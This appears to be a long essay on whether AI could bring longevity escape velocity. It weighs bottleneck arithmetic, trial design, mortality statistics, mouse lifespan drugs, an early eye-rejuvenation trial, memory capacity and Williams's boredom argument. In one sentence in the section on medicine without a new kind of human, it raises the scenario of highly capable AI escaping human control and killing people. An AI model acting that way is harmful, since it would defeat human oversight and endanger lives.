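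This impressive result supports Amodei on one point, since a general model can now do design work that used to need specialist tools. If every design had the same independent chance, 20 attempts would produce at least one binder about 90% of the time. But nine designs in ten failed, and nobody knew which until the laboratory had made and tested them. A protein that binds its target is a long way from a drug, and further still from a treatment for ageing. Faster design therefore shortens a stage that may not have been the slow one. Anthropic, Amodei's own company, writes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that many parts of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific capability.

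If a share p of a project's time cannot shrink, even infinitely fast AI can speed the project up by a factor of at most 1/p. The fourfold speed-up that escape velocity needs is therefore out of reach if more than a quarter of the time is fixed, and Amodei's tenfold speed-up if more than a tenth is. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios of this kind, which are based partly on 207,000 research sessions and are not meant as forecasts. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with present AI, and rises 15- or 16-fold if AI takes over every step that is not physical. Biology and chemistry gain less because laboratory work holds them back, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

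De Grey's mouse experiment gives an idea of how much research time is fixed. The mice normally live three years, and treatment starts when they are two. Showing that the treatment has trebled their remaining life takes three more years, however clever the person or machine that designed it.

Amodei accepts that experiments impose a minimum delay but thinks that AI could run very many of them in parallel, so a long delay need not prevent a high rate of output. If researchers start a new three-year mouse experiment every week, they get a result every week after the first three years. This is a good argument for independent discoveries, but it works less well for de Grey's successive generations of therapy. The second generation has to repair the damage that the first leaves behind, and some of that damage may become visible only in patients who have lived long enough.

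He would also say that surveys from 2026 test the wrong thing, because they measure AI as an assistant, while he is forecasting AI that runs the whole research process, including the laboratory. That is fair, so the evidence counts against the premise only for now. How soon that changes depends on robots as much as on AI's reasoning. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder once animals are involved.

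Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed, all users of a ChatGPT plan for academics, expect AI to speed up discovery in their fields. The paper also warns that gains in some tasks may have little effect if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. A recent example is Robin, an AI system that Blekhman describes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Robin took hours to identify a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a disease of old age and a leading cause of blindness. The same work would take a human team weeks or months. If testing the candidate takes eight years, saving three months at the start shortens the whole process by about 3%.

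### Shorter trials

Amodei thinks that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. Researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit, while a large one is obvious. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and argues that two months would have been enough.

De Grey's repairs would be much easier to test than drugs that slow ageing. Suppose a trial compares 5,000 treated and 5,000 untreated people, all about 70, who would each have a 2% chance of dying within a year without treatment. A repair that took eight years off their biological age would halve the death rate at once, so about 50 treated people would die in the first year against 100 untreated, a gap too large to be luck. A drug that made people age at half speed would lead to about 98 deaths against 100, a difference no trial of that size could detect.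 The drug's effect would grow with time, but even after ten years the treated group's death rate would be only about 35% lower.

A one-year trial cannot show that a repair still works after 30 years, or that nothing new goes wrong at 130. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might have doubled the human lifespan within his five to ten years without yet knowing it. He mainly hopes for a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows how fast a person is ageing, so that trials need not wait for deaths. The biomarker would have to stay reliable once drug developers started trying to improve it. A drug that improved a blood test without slowing ageing would be worse than useless, because people would think it worked.

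Kurzweil expects that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce some of the key evidence on a drug's safety and efficacy in hours, using far more simulated patients than any trial could recruit. He expects simulated trials to eventually replace human ones. He grants that a simulation might miss something and wrongly show a dangerous drug to be safe, but he argues that faster approval would also save many lives and that the technology will prove reliable.

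For an ordinary drug that might be a reasonable trade. Ageing poses a further problem, because researchers can trust a simulator only after comparing its predictions with what happens to real people, and nobody has ever been 130. A simulator might still make accurate predictions about such ages if it modelled the body's chemistry well enough, and intelligence could help greatly with that. Codreanu told Gamble that clinical testing is core to the scientific method and that people will still have to validate results in the short and medium term. Kurzweil's forecast that escape velocity will arrive around 2032 falls well within that period. Gefen observes that most current longevity research consists of cell studies, animal trials or preliminary work in people, often aimed at a single disease.

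Trials are therefore the weakest part of the argument for an early date. They are a less serious obstacle to reaching escape velocity later, because biomarkers and simulators could improve as long-term results came in.

### Reaching people in time

Amodei wrote in 2024 that, on an aggressive timetable, the medical advances he predicted would arrive in seven to twelve years, between 2031 and 2036. At present death rates, an 80-year-old with a yearly risk of death near 6% has about a 41% chance of living ten more years and about a 5% chance of living twenty. For a 60-year-old with a 1% risk, the chances are 85% and 58%. Most people who are now 80 would therefore not survive a ten-year delay.

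The therapies also have to reach people. Amodei thinks medicine has a better record here than most technologies, because doctors and patients generally use a drug once it exists. Kurzweil compares life extension with the mobile phone, which began as a luxury for the rich and is now used by billions. The comparison is weak because phones became cheap along with computer chips, while cell therapy needs clinics, staff and follow-up as well as computation. De Grey was less optimistic, and warned that people might fight over rejuvenation if access to it resembled access to AIDS drugs at the time. He proposed that governments set money aside early, because he expected that a population without frail people would no longer need pensions.

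Staying at escape velocity would also require continued access to new treatments. A few doses of a vaccine may protect someone for life, but a person at escape velocity depends on each new generation of therapy arriving on schedule. If a war or a bankrupt health service cuts off new treatments for eight years, that person's risk of death roughly doubles. A population might therefore reach escape velocity while many of its members do not, and people who reach it could later fall below it.

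### Medicine without a new kind of human

None of this requires changing the human species, and Amodei treats longer life separately from changes to the mind. He expects AI to improve people's moods and mental abilities through neuroscience, but he does not expect mind uploading within the five to ten years his forecast covers, even with powerful AI.

AI could also bring about the singularity without longevity escape velocity, or the reverse. It could surpass every human scientist, and so meet Vinge's definition of the singularity, while patients still waited decades for trial results. Or more modest AI could help biologists reach escape velocity before any machine started redesigning itself, as Kurzweil predicts. De Grey's original plan required money and about seven kinds of repair, but no superhuman intelligence. So there is some chance of escape velocity without a singularity, and news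 about AI should raise estimates of the chance of escape velocity only by as much as AI speeds up the slowest stages of medicine.

Superhuman AI could also shorten lives. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on Amodei's follow-up essay of January 2026, describes his shift from the benefits of AI to its dangers. If highly capable AI escaped human control and killed people, better medicine would not save them, so the chance that superhuman AI would bring escape velocity depends on its safety as well as its intelligence.

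## What the evidence on human ageing shows

Any forecast of much longer life, with or without AI, has to start from what medicine has done about ageing so far. Death records show part of this. If treatments had begun to slow ageing, death rates in old age would be falling faster than before, and the first signs should appear in the countries where people already live longest.

### The longest-lived populations

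In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, and his colleagues predicted that life expectancy would level off at about 85 (88 for women and 82 for men). In October 2024 he and three co-authors published a test of that prediction in *Nature Aging*. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they compared death rates and life expectancies from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain), as well as Hong Kong and the United States. Improvement slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, which were probably exceptions because most of their gains came late.

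Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of six and a half years over the period, or about 0.22 years per year, according to UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Olshansky's team reserved the term "radical life extension" for gains of about 0.3 years per year, the twentieth-century pace. Most of the populations did not reach even that rate, and longevity escape velocity would require more than three times as much.

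In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, the team also calculated that an average of 5.1% of newborn girls and 1.8% of newborn boys would reach 100. The shares were highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8% and 4.4%, and were 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States. The team concluded that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men. In their abstract, reproduced in a notice from the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR, 2024), they call radical life extension implausible in this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed".

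Olshansky thinks the slowdown was inevitable, because curing diseases one at a time adds less and less to life expectancy. He writes in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that curing cancer would add only about three years and curing heart disease about four and a half. Curing cancer, cardiovascular disease and diabetes together would bring life expectancy to about 90.

Curing a major disease would add only a few years of life, because the people it saved would still be old and would soon die of something else. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose cancer causes a quarter of deaths at every age. A cure would then cut everyone's mortality hazard by a quarter. Since the hazard doubles about every eight years, this is like making everyone 8 × log₂(1/0.75) years younger, or about 3.3 years. If heart disease causes a third of deaths, curing it would be like making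 everyone about 4.7 years younger.

According to the paper's figures, raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% fall in death rates from all causes, close to the 8.3% that the doubling rule gives, but raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% fall. If that is right, the rule underestimates how hard it is to raise life expectancy for people who already live very long.

### Forecasts for people now alive

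Olshansky's team used period life expectancy, which is how long a person would live on average if they faced a single year's death rates at every age. Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life of people born in a given year. It is the better measure of how long people live, but nobody can complete it until most of the cohort has died.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast the remaining death rates of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 could have expected to live to 100 on average. The six methods instead forecast gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, a slowdown of 37% to 52%, and no cohort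 in the study was forecast to reach an average of 100.

To test whether forecasting methods tend to underestimate life expectancy, the team ran five of them on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lives were already on record. For the leading country, the average error was 0.4 to 2.4 years, depending on the method, and some methods consistently forecast too low. Errors of that size could account for 13% to 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, but not all of it. The method with the smallest error in this test also forecast the mildest slowdown, which makes a slowdown of 37% more believable than one of 52%.

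Most of the slowdown has little to do with ageing. In Switzerland, which often led the rankings, more than half of it came from children under five, and 70% from people under twenty. Few Swiss children now die, so further falls in child mortality can add little to life expectancy. The researchers observed those deaths rather than forecasting them. The contribution from people over 60 barely changed, falling from 0.11 years per cohort to 0.09. When the researchers doubled the projected fall in death rates, the total gain rose only from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort. They say their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit to human life.

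National averages can also hide places where progress continues. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, tracked 450 regions in 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people, from 1992 to 2019. Men's annual gain in life expectancy fell from about 100 days in the early 1990s to 55 by 2018–19, and women's fell from about 72 to 35. But in the 10% of regions with the highest life expectancy, men still gained 77 days a year during the 2010s and women 44. Gains slowed far more in the regions with the lowest life expectancy, where men's fell from 129 days a year in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s.

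The regions in the leading tenth change over time. Those that led in the early 1990s slowed down, and others overtook them. Western inner London rose from 132nd place to first for men between 2005 and 2019, presumably in part because of who moved there. Olshansky's general reply to evidence from such groups is that some people can run a mile in under four minutes but most never will.

The same study still gives some reason to doubt his ceiling on the share of people who reach 100. Bonnet and colleagues found that deaths between the ages of 55 and 74 had become the main problem. Women's risk of dying in that age range fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7% a year in the 2010s, and it rose in parts of Germany. Between 75 and 84, however, the risk went on falling by about 1.5% a year. The chance of survival is e^(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly hazards, so a 5.1% chance of reaching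 100 means an H of 2.98 and a 15% chance means an H of 1.90. The average long-lived population would therefore break the ceiling for women if death rates fell by 36% at every age, which would take about thirty years at 1.5% a year. Hong Kong's women need a fall of only about 8%, which would take about five years.

This assumes that the published shares come from 2019 death rates, as they appear to. If they do, the ceiling rests on a judgement that the present decline will soon end. The poor figures for people aged 55 to 74 give that judgement some support, but those for people over 75 don't. Even so, a fall of 1.5% a year is less than a fifth of the fall needed to keep a person's risk of death from rising with age.

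### What old trends can't rule out

Many researchers accept Olshansky's data but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, makes the main objection in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). He agrees that medicine did not slow human ageing between 1990 and 2019, but says that nobody put into practice any treatment meant to do so. Public health aimed to get more people to old age, and it succeeded. Records from those years show how long people live with that kind of medicine, but not whether a different kind would break the limit. Mair worries that readers will conclude that riskier research into slowing ageing is hopeless and stop funding it.

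Aubrey de Grey told the website that published *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* that the paper gives solid evidence that lifespans will rise by more than another decade only if medicine makes fundamental breakthroughs against ageing. But he found no argument in the paper that such breakthroughs are implausible, although its title calls radical life extension implausible.

Olshansky largely grants this. He told UIC that the limit is "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and that research on the biology of ageing could push through it. In an essay he goes further and says the last few decades have proved that ageing can be modified. His reason is that natural selection could not have built a mechanism that kills people after a certain age, because in the past too few people lived long enough for it to matter.

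So both sides agree that without treatments for ageing itself, lives will lengthen slowly. They disagree about how likely such treatments are, and death records provide very little evidence about that. Predictions about mortality have been wrong before. Bonnet and colleagues recall that in the 1960s many people thought mortality had stopped falling for good because infectious diseases were nearly beaten, but then better prevention and treatment of heart disease started it falling again. Those advances restored the old trend, but they did not stop the risk of death from rising with age, as agelessness would require.

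In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad says the 2024 paper changes nothing, because both men agreed from the start that he would need a breakthrough in treating ageing to win.

### What works in mice

Austad bases his optimism on animal studies. In *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) count at least three diets, five single-gene mutations and eight drugs that slow ageing in mice. Diets were the first of these to be discovered, when researchers found in 1935 that rodents fed about 30% less lived longer.

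Weak experiments are common in this field. A drug can seem to lengthen life because the untreated mice were unusually sickly, or all the mice were genetically identical and prone to one disease. The Interventions Testing Program of the US National Institute on Aging guards against this by using genetically mixed mice of both sexes, repeating every experiment at three sites and publishing failures. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports that the programme has tested 62 drugs and that about a quarter had positive effects, mostly in males. Austad and colleagues list fourteen drugs or combinations that worked, nine of them only in males. The diabetes drug canagliflozin lengthened the lives of males and shortened those of females when the mice started it at 16 months.

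The best single drug for extending lifespan in mice is rapamycin, which doctors use mainly to stop patients from rejecting transplanted organs. It raised median lifespan, the age by which half the animals have died, by 23% in males and 26% in females. Combining it with acarbose, a diabetes drug, raised median lifespan by 29% in males. At least twelve other groups have studied rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, and *Bench to bedside* calls it the most reproducible compound of its kind. It still works when mice start taking it in late middle age, which matters for anyone hoping to treat people who are already old.

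Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025) reported a larger effect outside that programme in *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*. They added trametinib, a melanoma drug, to the food of mice from the age of six months, with or without rapamycin in alternate weeks. Each group had about 100 females or 120 males.

| Treatment | Gain in median lifespan, females | Gain in median lifespan, males |
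|---|---|---|
| Trametinib | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Rapamycin | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| Both | 34.9% | 27.4% |

Maximum lifespan also increased, by 32.4% in females and 26.1% in males. The mice had fewer liver tumours and less inflammation, but they could not run for longer on a treadmill, and those given rapamycin had high blood sugar. The result comes from one laboratory and one mouse strain, so it needs to be replicated.

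A mouse that would have lived three years gains one year if its lifespan increases by a third. Some mutations extend life more than that. Dwarf mice with a defective pituitary gland live over 40% longer, but only if they lack growth hormone when young. Giving them the hormone for six weeks early in life eliminated the gain, so an adult patient could hardly get the same benefit.

Mice given these treatments still aged. In *Life Extension via Genetic/Drug Interventions Occurs by Delaying the Onset of Aging*, Phillips, Sedore and colleagues (2024) separated the period before ageing sets in from the accelerating decline that follows. With four genetic and three chemical interventions, the extra life came from ageing that began later and then went on at its usual pace. If the same holds for people, a drug that postponed ageing by ten years would give a 90-year-old the risk of death of an 80-year-old,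 and that risk would still double every eight years.

The evidence is less clear in animals closer to us. Of two long experiments on rhesus monkeys, one found that restricted feeding lengthened life and the other did not, perhaps because its comparison animals were already lean. In a two-year human trial, participants could not keep to the severe diets given to laboratory animals, but even modest restriction improved measures of heart and metabolic health. Gkioni and colleagues cite studies in which older people who briefly took rapamycin-type drugs responded better to a flu vaccine and caught fewer infections. No trial has shown that a drug lengthens human life by slowing ageing.

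### Making cells younger

Most of these treatments slow or postpone the changes of ageing, but cellular reprogramming aims to reverse them. In work that won a Nobel Prize in 2012, Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Doing this throughout the body would be harmful, because heart and nerve cells would lose their specialised functions. Partial reprogramming stops the process early, which is meant to restore youthful patterns of gene activity while preserving the cell's identity.

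In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and collaborators used three of the four genes in mice with damaged optic nerves. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that the nerve cells regrew, and that the treatment reversed vision loss in aged mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that can cause blindness. Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, then tested the method in rodents and monkeys. On 9 June 2026 the company announced that it had treated the first person.

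The treatment, ER-100, has three parts:

- A harmless virus, injected once into the eye, carries the genes OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4 into the retinal cells whose long fibres make up the optic nerve.
- The genes stay off until the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, which acts as a switch.
- After eight weeks of daily doxycycline, the patient stops taking it and the genes turn off again.

The switch matters because reprogramming might push some cells towards cancer. That risk also makes the eye a sensible place to start. Matt Kaeberlein, who co-wrote the 2026 mouse review, told Ledford that life-threatening side effects are less likely there than in some other organs.

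Life Biosciences reported interim results at the American Academy of Ophthalmology's annual meeting in October 2026. Park (2026) covered them for Time in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. Three people with glaucoma had received the lowest dose. According to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*, none had a serious adverse event in the first 56 days. In two of the three, at least 28% of the points in a standard test of the field of vision improved by more than 4 decibels, meaning that the patient could see a light there about two and a half times fainter than before. The trial has since tripled the dose.

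These are encouraging results from a very small trial. Everyone involved knew the patients were receiving the treatment, and there was no untreated group for comparison. People often do better on visual field tests with practice, and scores in damaged parts of the eye vary a good deal from one visit to the next. A treatment that seriously harmed one patient in five would still harm none of the first three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a cancer could take years to appear. Researchers plan to enrol 18 participants aged 40 to 85 and follow them for up to five years, according to the trial's registry entry on the website Tundra Space.

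If the larger trial confirms everything, it would show that a class of nerve cells that does not normally regrow in adults can recover some function after damage. That would matter for ageing, since nerve cells in much of the brain also fail to regrow and surgeons cannot replace a brain as they might a kidney. It would not show that the cells are younger. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist at the Centre for Eye Research Australia, told Ledford that whether they are, and whether reprogramming could lengthen life, are bigger questions. A glaucoma patient whose sight improves still has the same heart, arteries and risk of dying.

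The company's chief scientific officer, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, says that it is treating age-related diseases one at a time and is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation now, though it hopes to get there. It also has results from mice with liver disease, which is a harder test because liver cells divide rapidly and nerve cells do not divide. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of extending life, notes that reprogramming has lengthened the remaining lives of aged animals. But treating every organ at once would be much harder than injecting one eye, since each organ would need its own method of delivering the genes and its own safe dose.

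### Animals that barely age

Some animals already have the resistance to ageing that laboratories are trying to produce. *Natural killer cell-based senotherapy*, a review of a possible treatment for ageing, mentions turtles and naked mole-rats as examples of "negligible senescence", in which the risk of death and the physical signs of ageing do not increase with age in the usual way.

The naked mole-rat, a mammal about the size of a mouse, is the most striking case. In 2018 biologists at Calico, the longevity company Larry Page helped launch, analysed more than 3,000 records of captive animals. After the animals matured, their chance of dying stayed at roughly one in 10,000 per day, and many lived past 30. Other biologists doubted whether the records contained enough very old animals to prove that the risk never rises. Even if they are right, the mole-rat lives far longer than a mouse, which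 rarely lives beyond three years.

Hydra, a freshwater polyp about a centimetre long, has a loose net of nerves but no brain. Ralf Schaible and colleagues reported in 2015 on 2,256 of them, kept in laboratories and observed for a combined 3.9 million days. Their death rate was only about 0.6% a year and did not increase with age. Hydra achieves this by constantly replacing its cells from stem cells. This would be a poor model for the human brain because, unlike hydra, people have memories that could be lost when cells are replaced.

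People's death rate also becomes flat, but only in extreme old age. Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, analysed 1,119 people who had died at 110 or older in 13 countries. Past that age, the risk of death levels off at about 50% a year. These people are therefore ageless by the definition used here, despite their high risk of death. One explanation for the levelling off is that frail people have already died, leaving an unusually tough group.

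| | Yearly risk of death once it is level | Average life still to come |
|---|---|---|
| People past 110 | About 50% | 1.4 years |
| Naked mole-rats | About 3.6% | 27 years |
| Hydra in the laboratory | About 0.6% | 170 years |
| People held at the risk of their early twenties | 0.07% | 1,400 years |

Pearce and Raftery estimate that a person who reaches 110 has about one chance in 6,600 of reaching Jeanne Calment's 122 years and about one in five trillion of reaching 150. The record can still rise slightly as more people reach 110. They estimate an 89% chance that somebody will reach 126 by 2100 and a 13% chance that somebody will reach 130. But having more people reach 110 would almost certainly not produce the 150-year-old Austad needs to win his bet.

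Mole-rats and hydra are not known for their intelligence, so an animal does not need to be highly intelligent to be ageless. But in data on 493 mammal species, González-Lagos, Sol and Reader found in 2010 that mammals with large brains for their body size live longer, even after allowing for diet and shared ancestry. They suggest that a large brain takes time and energy to grow, but makes up for this by helping the animal survive. If so, intelligence lengthens life by helping animals avoid danger, and they need to live long for it to be worth having.

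A correlation between species is also weak evidence of what would happen to an individual. Elephants live longer than mice, but growing larger does not make a person live longer. Likewise, the comparison gives no reason to expect that an implant that doubled a person's memory would slow the ageing of their arteries. Evolution matched each species' body to its way of life over millions of generations, and even then the link between brain size and lifespan does not hold for the mole-rat, which has a tiny brain and lives a long time. Great intelligence might still help researchers discover treatments, but patients would not need it to benefit.

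### Ageless but otherwise ordinary people

Nothing in this evidence suggests that a person would have to change in other ways to become ageless. The drugs that lengthen the lives of mice otherwise change them little, though there are minor drawbacks. Females on rapamycin, for example, did slightly worse in a maze. ER-100 acts on nerve cells in the eye and is meant to restore ordinary sight.

No treatment has stopped the death rate from rising with age in humans or any other mammal that normally ages. The best mouse treatments seem to postpone this rise, which adds only a fixed number of years. Keeping the death rate flat would require repairs that doctors could repeat before the damage returned, as de Grey proposed. The closest approach in human trials is reprogramming, in which an antibiotic switches on added genes. If those genes stay in the cells, a second course of the antibiotic could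 in principle switch them on again without another injection.

Researchers would have to show that repeated courses keep working, that they are safe in tissues that divide quickly, and that they reach enough of the body to lower death rates. Austad and colleagues hope to get answers sooner by measuring twelve traits that slow-ageing mice seem to share. If people share them too, they could serve as the biomarkers that Amodei hopes for, but they are still only candidates, even in mice. Until such biomarkers work in people, researchers will have to judge success by the death rate of the old. In Western Europe, the rate for people aged 75 to 84 has been falling by about 1.5% a year, the same modest pace as in the 1990s.

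## Whether endless life requires a changed mind

A person whose body never aged could keep the mind they had at forty. That might suit someone who wants to live to 150, but Vinge thought it would fail anyone who wants to live for ever. He wrote in 1993 that a mind of unchanging capacity would, after "a few thousand years", look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". To live indefinitely, the mind itself must grow. This is the necessity link, and it gives the best philosophical reason for treating radical transformation and immortality as one project. Set out in steps, the argument is:

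1. Given enough time, a mind of fixed capacity must repeat itself or forget.
2. A life of repetition or forgetting is not worth prolonging without end.
3. Only a mind that keeps growing avoids both.
4. So an endless life worth having needs a mind that keeps growing.

The argument is valid. It concerns what would make endless life good rather than whether it is possible, since a well-repaired body could last a million years with a mind that only repeated itself. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for Wired, Kelly asked Vinge about his dream in life, and Vinge said that he wanted to be much smarter and to live for ever. He thought a lifespan of 10,000 years would be "a strange thing to ask for" without the extra intelligence, because people lack the depth to use it.

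Bostrom agrees, in a note to his essay on becoming posthuman, that an extremely long life would become static or repetitive unless mental growth continued. His main case for growth rests instead on the range of possible lives, which he argues is enormously larger for a posthuman than for someone with present human capacities. Longer lives allow more life courses, and greater minds allow more thoughts and feelings. He illustrates this with a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and the sea, and tells the villagers that so large a country probably holds great riches.

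Some of those riches would require both a long life and greater mental capacity. Bostrom imagines a 170-year-old who speaks a language that took a century to develop from English. An unaugmented person could not follow it however long they lived, and an augmented person who died at 80 would not have seen it mature. But this shows only that growth could make a long life better. People whose minds never changed may miss such riches and still have good reason to go on living.

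### How long a memory lasts

Published estimates of how fast people store information and how much they can store allow a rough test of Vinge's "few thousand years". The estimates measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people retain about two bits of information for each second they spend reading text, looking at pictures or listening to words and music. As Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer analysed experiments in which people took sensitive tests minutes or days after studying such material. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, which showed how much of a score came from guesswork. Landauer calculated the rate by dividing the information people had kept by the time they had spent on it. Over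 a lifetime, it gives somewhat more than a billion (10⁹) bits, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

A billion bits is Landauer's estimate of how much people remember, not of how much they can remember. He made this distinction in the title of his reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). If a billion bits were the limit, a person taking in two bits a second for 16 waking hours a day would fill their memory in about 24 years, and would then have to lose something to learn anything more.

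The best starting point for estimating how much the brain can store is the synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell signals to another. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used an electron microscope to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories. They looked for pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had made on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. In 17 pairs from three animals the sizes nearly matched, with a typical variation of about 8%. Synapses in the sample varied sixtyfold in size, so about 26 sizes could be told apart, each some 17% larger than the last. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, each synapse could store 4.7 bits.

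The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, so at 4.7 bits per synapse its memory could hold at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second, a person awake 16 hours a day would store about 42 million bits a year. On these figures the memory would take 11 million years to fill, and Vinge's estimate would be too low by a factor of several thousand.

The upper limit is almost certainly far too generous. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, do nearly the same multiplication and call the result a vast overestimate, because it assumes that any combination of connections would make a working brain. They also put the rate at which people take in information higher, at about ten bits a second. An expert typist, for example, types ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A memory champion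 who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed 18 bits a second. Even someone who took in ten bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire only 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than a ten-thousandth of the upper limit. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has plenty of room to store things inefficiently. If it does, memory fills much sooner:

| Share of the synaptic limit that can hold memories | Years to fill at 2 bits a second | Years to fill at 10 bits a second |
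|---|---|---|
| All of it | 11 million | 2.2 million |
| One part in 1,000 | 11,000 | 2,200 |
| One part in 10,000 | 1,100 | 220 |

Vinge's estimate of a few thousand years therefore holds only if the brain can use about a thousandth of its theoretical capacity, and nobody knows the real share. The column for ten bits a second also assumes that people keep everything they take in, which they don't. Other errors could push the figures either way. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, and an objection that the ten-bit limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. According to *Graceful forgetting* (2025), the brain may also store memories in structures within cells or even in DNA, with potentially far more capacity than synapses. Vinge's estimate is possible,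 but the arithmetic gives little reason to prefer it to one a thousand times longer.

### Full memories and tape loops

A mind can fill its memory without starting to repeat itself like a tape loop. To repeat itself exactly, it would have to return to an earlier state in the same surroundings. A memory of only a billion bits has 2^1,000,000,000 possible states, a number about 300 million digits long. A finite mind that never ends must eventually return to an old state, but it need not do so within any period that matters to a human being.

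The world would also keep supplying new material. Someone who read a new book every week for 3,000 years would get through about 156,000, a small part of what a large national library holds today. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an average adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, mostly the meanings of words. At that rate, learning all of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages would take about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or one part in 5,000 of the synaptic limit. At 18 years each, the time they allow a child, it would also take 126,000 years. Few people would want to try, which suggests that Vinge's complaint is better read as a claim that an unchanged person will lose interest even though the world still has new things to do.

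Forgetting is much more likely than exact repetition, and everyone already does it. *Graceful forgetting* describes memory as a process that repeatedly summarises and compresses old material to make room for new. Suppose a brain can hold 1,000 years of life in the detail that people keep now. At age 10,000, its owner might remember only the last thousand years, or might remember their whole life in a tenth of the detail. The second option resembles how a seventy-year-old remembers being seven, and few seventy-year-olds think that losing such detail makes it pointless to go on living.

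People who live extremely long lives may have trouble finding memories before they run out of room to store them. Language Log's *Too much information* quotes research by Michael Ramscar and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that older people do worse on many mental tests largely because they have more memories to search, and less because their brains are declining. If so, a thousand-year-old might think slowly even with most of their memory capacity unused. Diaries and search engines would help, and using them does not require becoming a different kind of being.

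A person who refused to forget would not need to grow very fast either. To keep every year in today's detail, memory has to expand in proportion to age. At 1,400, the average lifespan of people held at a youthful death rate, it would have to be about 18 times as large as an 80-year-old's. That would probably count as a posthuman capacity by Bostrom's definition, but the person could otherwise be ordinary. Vinge talked to Kelly about minds a million or a billion times bigger than ours, but at this rate a person would not need a millionfold increase for 80 million years. Vinge also doubted whether a mind that had grown so much would still be the original person, which is a problem for any version of the argument that requires growth on his scale.

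### Elina Makropulos

The philosophical debate about whether endless life would become boring starts from Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case", named after a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, has reached the age of 342 by taking an elixir of life. Cryonics (1991), a magazine for supporters of cryonics, quotes Williams's description of her life as having come to "boredom, indifference and coldness". She refuses another dose and dies. Williams accepted that death is an evil but thought we should still be glad that we die, and the magazine lists this among "the oddest arguments" in favour of death.

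The argument depends on what Williams called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, as the wish to finish a novel or see a child grow up might. Other desires, such as the wish for a comfortable bed, matter only if the person is going to be alive anyway. Williams thought an immortal would face a dilemma. If Elina keeps the same character, her categorical desires will eventually run out, because everything that could happen to a woman of that character, and make sense to her, will already have happened. If her character changes enough to give her new desires, she has no clear reason to look forward to the year 5000, since its pleasures will belong to someone who cares about other things.

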